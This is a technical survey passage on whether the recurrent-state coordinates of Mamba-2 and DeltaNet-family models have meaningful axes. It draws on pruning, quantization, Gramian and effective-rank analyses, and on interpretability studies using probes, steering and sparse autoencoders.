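If each coordinate responds to one rare feature of the text, its value is close to zero at most tokens and large at a few. Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is the average fourth power of a value's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so rare large values raise it sharply. A coordinate that equals 1 at one token in a hundred, −1 at another and 0 at the rest has a kurtosis of 50, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

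Rotation mixes many such coordinates, and a sum of many independent values is close to normal. If 128 independent coordinates each have a kurtosis of 50, a random rotation lowers the average kurtosis to about 4. A drop like this in a trained model would be good evidence that its features line up with its axes.

High kurtosis does not show that the axes are special unless it is compared with the kurtosis of rotated coordinates. Suppose the 128 coordinates are independent and normal with equal variance, but the whole vector is ten times larger at one token in a hundred. Every coordinate then has a kurtosis of about 77, and so does every rotated coordinate, because the heavy tails come from the unusual tokens rather than the axes.

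Another test is ablation, which means deleting part of a model and measuring how much worse it predicts. Setting the n-th entries of B_t and C_t to zero deletes coordinate n. Subtracting each vector's component along any other direction deletes that direction. If the axes carry separate content, some coordinates should matter much more than a typical random direction, and others much less.

Here too, finding that the coordinates are unequal is not enough. For example, a two-dimensional state might have variance 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction, with these directions tilted 30 degrees from the axes. The two coordinates then have variances of 7 and 3. Deleting the lower-variance one loses 3 units of variance, while deleting one at random loses 5 on average, so selecting by variance beats random selection. But if the axes were rotated at random, deleting the lower-variance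 coordinate would lose only about 2.5 on average, so the original axes are worse than typical ones even though selection works on them.

The same thing happens in larger states. Suppose a state with 128 coordinates varies equally along seven random directions and not at all along the others. The half of its coordinates that vary least would then hold only about 30% of the variance. A pruning method could exploit this even if no coordinate had a meaning of its own.

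### Removing half of Mamba-2's state coordinates

*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) removes state coordinates from trained Mamba-2 models to save memory. The main model has 1.3 billion parameters and 48 layers. The heads in each layer share 128 state coordinates, for a total of 6,144 across the model. Removing a coordinate deletes a column from the state of every head in that layer.

They ran the model on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the states and the read vectors C_t. Each coordinate contributes its state entry times the matching entry of C_t to an output. They scored each coordinate by the root mean square of these products over tokens, heads and channels, and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They did this one layer at a time so that the scores in later layers reflected the earlier removals.

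The table compares removing coordinates by this score, at random, and by smallest weight. The intact model has a perplexity of 13.17.

| Coordinates removed | Lowest score | Random | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.24 | 13.52 | 427.7 |
| 30% | 13.51 | 15.04 | 22.39 |
| 50% | 14.23 | 17.77 | 29.34 |
| 70% | 16.16 | 30.14 | 39.96 |
| 90% | 25.07 | 64.21 | 69.49 |

Removing half of the coordinates by score raises perplexity by 8%, while removing a random half raises it by 35%. Some coordinates therefore matter more than others, but the two-dimensional example shows that this can happen even when the axes are arbitrary.

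Menezes and Kyrillidis compared the scores of all 6,144 coordinates with the size of their weights in W_B and W_C and found no positive correlation. Some coordinates with small weights were very active, and some with large weights did little. Weight size alone is therefore a poor guide to which coordinates are important. The comparison doesn't show whether the axes are special, because both measurements use the same axes.

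Removing the 10% of coordinates with the smallest weights does far more damage than removing the smallest 30%. If the larger set contains the smaller one, as it should when both follow the same ranking, then deleting more coordinates undoes some of the damage. The contributions of some pairs of coordinates may normally cancel, so that deleting one does more damage than deleting both. Whatever the cause, the effects of deleting individual coordinates are not additive, which counts against treating each coordinate as a self-contained memory.

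The scoring method also ignores how coordinates vary together. Menezes and Kyrillidis justify this by pointing out that, with one decay factor per head, each coordinate has an independent recurrence. This remains true after any rotation, so it is no reason to prefer the original coordinates. Coordinates with independent recurrences can also hold correlated contents, because they all receive input from the same tokens. Menezes and Kyrillidis also note that a pruning method for the original Mamba ranks coordinates using the diagonal entries of A. In Mamba-2 these entries are all equal within a head, so they can't be used to rank its coordinates.

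The effect of random removal varied widely across model sizes. In four of the five models, removing a random half of the coordinates raised perplexity by between 31% and 76%. In the model with 780 million parameters, it raised perplexity from 14.97 to 5,197, while removal by score raised it only to 16.13. In Zamba2-1.2B, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, random removal raised perplexity from 11.15 to 451.7, while removal by score raised it to 11.80.

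Such collapses suggest that these models depend on a few coordinates that the random draw happened to remove. In a randomly rotated basis, the content of those coordinates would be spread over all 128. Removing any random half would then lose roughly half of that content, so all random draws should do similar damage. The collapses are therefore weak evidence of alignment. A much better test would repeat the removal with many random draws, before and after a rotation.

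### Channel selection in Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2

Nazari and Rusch compared several ways of choosing which key channels to keep. The convolution restricts all of them to the original axes. Their gradient method estimates how much the loss depends on each channel's weights. Their rank-based method uses recorded keys and queries to pick channels that are as far from linearly dependent as possible. The other methods choose channels by weight size, by weight size times input size, or at random.

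For a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing half of the key channels gave these perplexities on WikiText-2:

| Selection | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Gradient | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| Random | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Weights times inputs | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Weights | 26.5 | 16.8 |

The intact model scored 16.8. It received no fine-tuning, which probably explains why some smaller models did better.

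Before fine-tuning, removing a random half of the channels raised perplexity by 12%, so this model does not depend heavily on any particular half. After brief fine-tuning, the choice of which half to remove hardly mattered on this test. It mattered somewhat more on LAMBADA, where perplexity was 9.7 for the intact model, 10.5 with channels selected by the gradient method, and 11.5 with random selection. If each channel held something unique and necessary, the loss of a random half should have been harder to repair.

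DeltaNet models without decay are much more sensitive to how channels are selected. At 370 million parameters, random selection raised perplexity from 29.8 to 1,033, while rank-based selection raised it only to 31.4. In a Gated DeltaNet of the same size, random selection raised perplexity from 28.8 to 35.5. The plain DeltaNet seems to rely on a few essential channels.

Results from the 370-million-parameter DeltaNet also help explain why weight size is a poor guide to which channels matter. Selecting channels by query weights alone gave a perplexity of 33.0, compared with 3,844 for key and query weights together and more than 425,000 for key weights alone. A channel with small key weights can still be essential, because its contribution also depends on how strongly the queries read it.

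In the same model, with three quarters of the channels removed, the gradient and rank-based methods each kept 32 channels per head, of which a median of 26 were the same. Two random selections would share about eight. Because the methods use different information, their agreement shows that they detect a real difference between channels. It doesn't show that the difference is specific to these axes, since the coordinates of an arbitrary basis would also be uneven, and two sensible scores would tend to agree on those too.

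The Mamba-2 results are less complete. Nazari and Rusch pruned Mamba-Codestral-7B, a model from Mistral with seven billion parameters, without fine-tuning it afterwards. Their comparison had no random selection at this size, but it did for a smaller Mamba-2 with three quarters of the state removed:

| Selection | 7 billion, half removed | 7 billion, three quarters removed | 370 million, three quarters removed |
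|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 14.5 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Gradient | 16.7 | 22.4 | 43.4 |
| Rank-based | 17.6 | 26.7 | 46.3 |
| Weights | 25.7 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| Random | – | – | 52.8 |

In the large model, gradient-based selection may outperform weight-based selection because it works well or because weight-based selection does worse than chance, as it did in the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 above. The small model's results are easier to interpret. Its best selection has a perplexity 18% lower than that of random selection, while selection by weight size does about as well as chance. This advantage is consistent with aligned axes, but also with arbitrary axes in a state that varies mostly along a few directions.

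### Outliers in quantized models

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, but it is sensitive to unusually large values. A common 8-bit method divides the range up to the largest value into 127 steps on each side of zero. If one entry is 127 and all the others are below 0.4, the others round to zero. Engineers who quantize state-space models therefore look closely at which coordinates are large.

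Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *Quamba2* that, in the last block of a Mamba-2 model with eight billion parameters, the same entries of B and C were large at every time step and for different inputs. This alone doesn't show that the coordinates are meaningful, because a vector that stays nearly constant has the same large entries at every step in any basis. For example, if B_t is always close to (3, 1), its first entry is always the larger one. After a 45-degree rotation it is always close to (1.41, 2.83), so its second entry is always the larger one.

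The block has eight groups of 128 coordinates. Chiang and colleagues report that only a few groups had large values, so they give each group its own quantization scale. Rotating the coordinates within each group would preserve the length of the group's vector, so this difference between groups would remain. We can therefore say that one group is more active than another without assuming anything about the axes within each group.

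Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Mamba*, examined the state of a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters. They found that some state coordinates had large values in every channel, and some channels had large values in every state coordinate. Each token adds an outer product of B_t and x_t to the state, so they trace the large state coordinates to B_t and the large channels to x_t. Using separate scales for state coordinates and channels helped them store the state with 4 bits per value. Their method reached a perplexity of 12.99 on Wikipedia text, while other methods did worse, at 21.18, even with 6 bits.

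They also prove that the variance of a state coordinate is proportional to the squared length of its row in W_B, under simplifying assumptions that include constant decay, normally distributed inputs with equal variance, and no convolution or SiLU. Menezes and Kyrillidis did not find the positive correlation between row length and activity that we would expect if row length explained activity in real models. Their activity score also includes C_t, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the operations the theorem leaves out matter a great deal.

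In *SSDi8*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Mamba-2's state. The size of the values varied up to fivefold between heads but was "relatively consistent" along the state dimension. They store the state in 8 bits and use one scale for all the state coordinates in a channel. In the eight-billion-parameter model, their complete method raised perplexity from 7.25 to 7.49, compared with 7.79 for Quamba2. If a few state coordinates were hundreds of times larger than the rest, a shared scale should have raised perplexity more.

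The studies looked at different models and layers, which may explain part of the disagreement. The number of bits also matters. If one coordinate is ten times larger than the others, the others still have about a dozen quantization steps on each side of zero with 8 bits, but none with 4 bits. Moderate outliers could therefore seriously affect Chen and colleagues' results but have very little effect on Kim and colleagues' results.

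Engineers often rotate away outliers in transformers with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size, so that each new coordinate contains an equal share of every old one. Chiang et al. and Kim et al. apply such rotations to the projections at the edges of a Mamba-2 block but leave B, C and the state in their original bases, so their results do not show how the state's original axes compare with rotated ones.

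In *MambaQuant*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied a Hadamard rotation to the original Mamba's state as it left the recurrence, but the state's coordinates still had unequal variances. In the two-dimensional example, a 45-degree rotation can make the variances less equal, changing them from 7 and 3 to about 8.5 and 1.5.

For some of the layer's weights, Xu and colleagues first rotate to the directions of greatest and least variance, then apply the Hadamard matrix. This makes all the variances exactly equal; in this example, both are 5. Variances are therefore unequal in most bases, and equalizing them requires a specially chosen basis.

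Xu and colleagues also argue that the recurrence itself amplifies outliers, because it repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix. With a constant input, a coordinate with a decay factor of 0.9 builds up to ten times what each token adds, while one with a factor of 0.5 builds up to only twice that. This can make Mamba's coordinates unequal. Within a Mamba-2 head, all key-side coordinates build up by the same multiple, so any outliers among them must come from what the tokens add.

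### The nearest thing to a rotated control

None of these pruning and quantization studies measured kurtosis or repeated an ablation after randomly rotating B and C in a trained Mamba-2 model. The closest test is Nazari and Rusch's compression of DeltaNet by principal components, mentioned earlier. In a 370-million-parameter model, they kept only the half of the components with the most variance or, as a check, only the half with the least.

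| What the model keeps | Separate filters | One filter per head |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 29.83 | 29.55 |
| Half of the channels, chosen by gradient | 31.75 | 33.73 |
| Components with the most variance | 320,000 | 156 |
| Components with the least variance | 240,000 | 61,000 |

Keeping the original channels worked much better than keeping the rotated components, but the rotation came before the convolution and SiLU, so it changed both models' outputs even before anything was removed. In the model with separate filters, keeping the best components was no better than keeping the worst, which suggests that the rotation alone had already ruined the model. The experiment confirms that the layer's operations depend on the axes, but it can't show how the state's contents are arranged.

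Rotating after SiLU would avoid this, so any difference in pruning would come from the choice of directions. But the extra step would cancel the savings from pruning, so engineers may have had little reason to try it.

Another measurement by Nazari and Rusch allows a rough comparison without a new experiment. For each head of the same DeltaNet, they stacked recorded keys and queries into a matrix and computed its largest singular value, which measures how far the vectors extend along their strongest direction. They then repeated this using only 32 of the 128 channels:

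| Channels | Largest singular value (median over heads) |
|---|---|
| All 128 | 49.4 |
| 32 chosen by rank | 49.4 |
| 32 chosen by gradient | 48.5 |
| 32 chosen at random | 13.3 |

In a typical head, a random quarter of the channels contained at most about 7% of the strongest direction's squared length, since the largest singular value for those channels was only 13.3. If the direction were random relative to the channels, they would contain about a quarter of its squared length, and the largest singular value could not be much below 24.7, half of the original. The 7% is approximate because each number in the table is a separate median.

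The strongest direction therefore seems to lie mostly in a few channels, which is evidence that this model's keys and queries line up with their axes. This also fits the model's collapse when it loses a random half of its channels. DeltaNet's convolution and SiLU could be enough to produce this alignment, so we can't tell from this result what would happen in a layer without them. We also can't conclude that these channels represent anything in the text, because the matrix includes the average key and query, and a few channels that are large at every token would give the same result.

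## Describing a state without relying on its axes

Someone interpreting a state without knowing whether its axes are special can report only quantities that stay the same under every allowed change of basis. The recurrence determines which changes are allowed. A purely additive recurrence with one decay factor allows any invertible map T on the key side, while the delta rule allows only rotations and reflections.

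| Quantity | Same after any invertible map | Same after a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores C_t^T B_s | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the state | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvalues of the product of the two Gramians | Yes | Yes |
| Lengths of write vectors and angles between them | No | Yes |
| Singular values and effective rank of the state | No | Yes |
| Size, kurtosis or contribution of one coordinate | No | No |

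### Scores, rank and Gramians

A claim such as "this head retrieves a name from forty tokens earlier" concerns the scores C_t^T B_s and the decays, so it holds in any coordinates. *LaTIM* (2025) measures this kind of interaction between pairs of tokens in Mamba and Mamba-2.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, instead splits each output into the contributions of single state coordinates. The recurrence in the original Mamba allows only rescaling and relabelling of the coordinates, which don't change the size of any contribution. In Mamba-2, the split depends on the axes. For example, the output of 5.5 in the earlier two-token example is 1.5 + 4 in the original coordinates, 0 + 5.5 after the rotation and 5.5 + 0 after the shear. Bhattacharya found that the most important coordinates change with the text in both models, but the Mamba-2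 finding describes only one choice of axes.

The rank of the state does not depend on the basis, because a change of basis turns H_t into H_t T^T and T is invertible. But the exact rank is not very informative for a trained model, since slight noise in every direction is enough to give the state full rank.

Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, avoid this problem by measuring the layer's weights between tokens instead of its state. They take the table of weights from all inputs before a given token to all outputs from that token on, and compute a soft count of its singular values. The table doesn't depend on the state's coordinates, so every equivalent recurrence gives the same count. In the earlier example where two read vectors each retrieved one of two inputs, the table has two singular values of 0.25, and the effective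 state-size is 2 in any basis. The exact rank of such a table limits how small the state can be, and for a selective model that limit depends on the text.

The two Gramians, mentioned earlier, measure how inputs fill the state and how outputs read it. For a stable time-invariant recurrence with one input and one output, they are

W_c = Σ_k A^k B B^T (A^T)^k

W_o = Σ_k (A^T)^k C C^T A^k

where k runs from 0 upwards. W_c is the controllability Gramian. For a direction v of length 1, v^T W_c v adds up how far a single input pushes the state along v, squared, over all later steps. W_o is the observability Gramian. If the state starts at v and receives no further input, v^T W_o v is the sum of the squared outputs.

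In Mamba-2, B, C and the decay change from token to token, so these fixed sums do not exist. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) replaces them with averages over recorded text. Its W_c is the average of B_t B_t^T, and its W_o is the average of C_t C_t^T. These averages ignore the size of the value x_t that each token writes.

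A change of basis turns W_c into T W_c T^T and W_o into T^-T W_o T^-1. In their product, T^T and T^-T cancel, leaving T W_c W_o T^-1. This is a similarity transform of W_c W_o, so the eigenvalues stay the same, and so do their square roots, the Hankel singular values.

For example, let W_c = diag(4, 1) and W_o = diag(1, 9). Their product is diag(4, 9), so the Hankel singular values are 2 and 3. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten changes W_c to diag(400, 1) and W_o to diag(0.01, 9). The first coordinate looks far more active, but the product and the Hankel singular values are unchanged. The pruning score of Menezes and Kyrillidis uses only the diagonal entries of such matrices, so it approximates this calculation one axis at a time.

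For time-invariant layers, but not selective ones, the Hankel singular values also give a bound on the output error caused by shrinking the state. *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) explains that if one drops the directions with the smallest values in the right coordinates, the error is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the dropped values.

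### Effective rank depends on scale

An effective rank measures how evenly a state's singular values are spread over its directions. Nazari and Rusch compute it by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. It is 1 if the state has only one direction, and it equals the number of directions if all are equally strong.

This number can change while every output stays the same. Take a head with two value channels and two key-side coordinates. Multiply the first entry of every write vector by ten, and divide the first entry of every read vector by ten:

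| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the state | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (10, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Read vector | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Output | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.01 |

Under the delta rule, this rescaling is possible only on the value side, where it has the same effect. In a complete Mamba-2 or DeltaNet layer, SiLU prevents rescaling on either side. A trained layer therefore has a definite effective rank, but an equivalent recurrence could have a different one.

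With that caveat, the measured values are low. Nazari and Rusch define utilization as the effective rank divided by its maximum. In a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters and 128 key dimensions, mean utilization over all heads was 0.053, an effective rank of about 7. Single heads ranged from 0.01 to 0.16. Rank-based pruning to 32 key dimensions raised mean utilization to 0.170 because the maximum shrank, while the effective rank fell to about 5.

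Other studies use the same term for different quantities. Suppose a state has one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01:

| Definition | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Sum of squares divided by the largest square | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio: squared sum of squares divided by sum of fourth powers | 1.03 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the sum of squares | 1 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values | 30 |
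| Singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest | 128 |

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the last definition in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*. In Qwen3-Next, which has Gated DeltaNet layers, they found that some heads come close to the maximum of 128 while others stay near zero. Shang and colleagues use the participation ratio and report medians between 1.16 and 1.33 for Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the example spectrum would count as nearly full by the definition Sun, Zhang and colleagues use and nearly empty by the participation ratio.

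Much of a state can be useful even when its effective rank is low. Shang and colleagues found that the strongest direction lies close to the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine between 0.88 and 0.95, so a nearly constant offset accounts for much of the low effective rank. When they cut every layer to a quarter of its state, the models kept only 5% of their ability to recall five-digit numbers from the text. The models kept 77% when the same total was divided unevenly, with more given to layers whose Hankel singular values fell off slowly. Sun and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-Next's low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning and that many high-rank heads were redundant.

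Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *SinkState* that the strongest directions carry little information about content. They recorded queries, keys and values in three hybrid models, one each with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention layers. The strongest direction accounted for 39% to 74% of these vectors' total squared length on books, and 72% to 90% on random tokens, which have no meaning to store.

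### Axes chosen by a rule

An interpreter who still wants coordinates can choose them by a rule that gives the same axes for every rotated copy of a model. One option is principal components, the directions along which the write vectors vary most. Another is the singular vectors of H_t, the strongest directions of the state at one moment. A third is balanced coordinates, in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal.

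The rules can rank the coordinates differently. In the example with W_c = diag(4, 1) and W_o = diag(1, 9), principal components of the write vectors rank the first coordinate higher because the model writes to it more. To balance the Gramians, we divide the first coordinate by √2 and multiply the second by √3. Both matrices become diag(2, 3), which ranks the second coordinate higher because the model reads it much more strongly. Balancing suits Mamba-2 because its single decay factor stays the same in the new coordinates.

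| Rule | Same axes after rescaling the state first | Axes unique up to sign if |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | No | All variances differ |
| Singular vectors of the state | No | All singular values differ |
| Balanced coordinates | Yes | All Hankel singular values differ and none is zero |

Balanced coordinates are unique up to sign when the Hankel singular values all differ. To see why, suppose T maps one balanced version to another with the same diagonal matrix Σ. Then T Σ T^T = Σ and T^-T Σ T⁻¹ = Σ. Multiplying the two equations gives T Σ² T⁻¹ = Σ², so T commutes with Σ² and, since the Hankel singular values are positive, with Σ too. The first equation then reduces to T T^T = I, so T is orthogonal. If the singular values all differ, T must also be diagonal, so it can only flip the signs of coordinates.

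If m values tie, any rotation among their m directions satisfies the rule equally well, which leaves m(m − 1)/2 free angles, as m equal decay factors do. Such ties are common when the axes are singular vectors. One model that Jiang and colleagues studied has Mamba-2 states of size 80 by 128. Each state has at most 80 nonzero singular values, so at least 48 of its 128 key-side directions tie at zero, and the choice of axes among them is arbitrary.

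Principal components with nearly equal variances are unique but unstable. If the write vectors have variances of 1.01 and 1.00 along two axes, a covariance of only 0.005 between them turns the principal components by 22.5 degrees. A different sample of text could easily change the covariance by that much. In such cases, it is safer to report the plane that the two components span.

Singular vectors also change as the state does, though the leading ones may stay in nearly the same subspace. Jiang and colleagues identified the eight strongest directions of the queries, keys and values in the first thousand tokens of each text. At 64,000 tokens, those directions still accounted for 71% to 88% of the vectors' squared length.

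Two of these rules have now been tested in practice. Both apply the change of basis after the convolution and SiLU, so it does not disturb those operations. This requires an extra matrix multiplication for each token, but Shang and colleagues calculate that the multiplication takes negligible computation compared with updating the state, so it does not cancel the savings from a smaller state.

Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, kept the leading principal components of the keys in a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters. They compared this with the rank-based channel selection of Nazari and Rusch at a quarter of the original state memory, without retraining:

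| State | Accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.5% | 2.290 |
| Principal components | 60.4% | 2.534 |
| Selected channels | 33.2% | 2.653 |

The choice of directions explains only part of the 27-point gap in accuracy. Wan and colleagues also gave some heads more directions than others, which alone raised accuracy by at least 14 points at every size they tried. They strengthened the writes to make up for the shortened keys, which added another 11 points at this size.

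Shang and colleagues tested balanced directions in Mamba-2. Halving the state with their method raised perplexity by 0.3 on average, compared with 1.6 for Menezes and Kyrillidis's coordinate selection. Shang and colleagues also divided the state unevenly between layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the directions. Their method projects orthogonally onto the subspace it keeps. Which directions are orthogonal depends on how the state's coordinates are scaled, so the reduced model also depends on that scaling, even though the Hankel singular values do not.

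Their measurements also bear on whether Mamba-2's own axes are special. They kept a balanced subspace with 64 of the 128 dimensions and measured how much of it the best 64 original coordinates could capture. These coordinates captured between 69% and 72%, compared with 55% for a random subspace. Rotating the state at random before this calculation would turn the balanced subspace into a random one, so arbitrary axes would give about 55%. The important directions in these models are therefore closer to the coordinate axes than expected by chance, but they do not coincide with the axes. The convolution and SiLU on B and C may cause this partial alignment.

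### Probes, steering and sparse dictionaries

Some interpretability methods look for directions in the state and do not need the coordinate axes. A linear probe predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of the state's entries. If the probe's weight matrix is M, then after a change of basis T, the weights M T⁻¹ give the same prediction. Steering adds a chosen direction to the state, and that direction can be transformed along with the basis. A sparse autoencoder describes each state as a sum of a few directions, or atoms, from a learned dictionary. Its training minimizes squared error, so rotating the state does not change which dictionary is best, but rescaling it does.

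These advantages apply only if the method reads the recurrent state and treats its coordinates alike. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, probe the state of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, but they first average each channel's 16 state coordinates into one number. That average depends on the axes, because flipping the sign of one coordinate in both B and C would change the average but not the model's outputs.

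The averaged states of different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. A probe for grammatical acceptability predicted the same label for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh conclude that the state is effectively constant. But a probe of the same averages classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy, so they carry information about the text. A large constant offset would explain the high cosine similarity without making the rest of the vector useless. Probing all 16 numbers per channel would avoid the dependence on axes.

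*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes its subject as Mamba's hidden state, but its autoencoder seems to read a layer's activations rather than the memory that the layer carries between tokens. The autoencoder takes vectors of 768 numbers, the width of the model's embeddings, whereas the recurrent state has 16 numbers for every channel.

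Their steering also relies on axes. They select 668 of 768 "subspaces", which appear to be single coordinates, and multiply each by two or five. This improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. That isn't evidence about what the recurrent state's coordinates hold, though the improvement may well be real.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, notes that earlier sparse autoencoders for Mamba and related models read the vectors that a layer produces. Young instead trained one on the state matrix of a small Qwen3.5 model with Gated DeltaNet layers. Each atom the autoencoder learned is an outer product, the same shape as the update that a token writes to the state. To test an atom, Young substituted it for one of the model's own writes and compared the resulting predictions with the originals. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the predictions less than deleting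 the write did. Substituting a random atom usually changed them more than deletion.

Young also derived a formula for how adding an atom changes the score of a possible next token. It multiplies the decays since the write by two inner products. One is between the atom's key-side direction and the later query, so it is the same in any coordinates, like C_t^T B_s. The formula predicted the measured changes almost perfectly for eight atoms in one head. Young then used it to choose directions to write into the state at three consecutive positions. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third of continuations.

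The results were weaker in other models. In a larger Qwen3.5 model, atoms did no better than deletion. In Mamba-2, they beat deletion at 88.1% of positions, but the formula failed and steering had no effect. Young attributes this to differences in the gate and the readout. Another possible cause is that Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal, although each head writes an outer product, as in Gated DeltaNet, so the Mamba-2 atoms had the wrong shape for the update they replaced.

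A dictionary does not supply a fixed set of axes either. When Young retrained one from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another run, so two researchers could study the same state and list almost entirely different directions.
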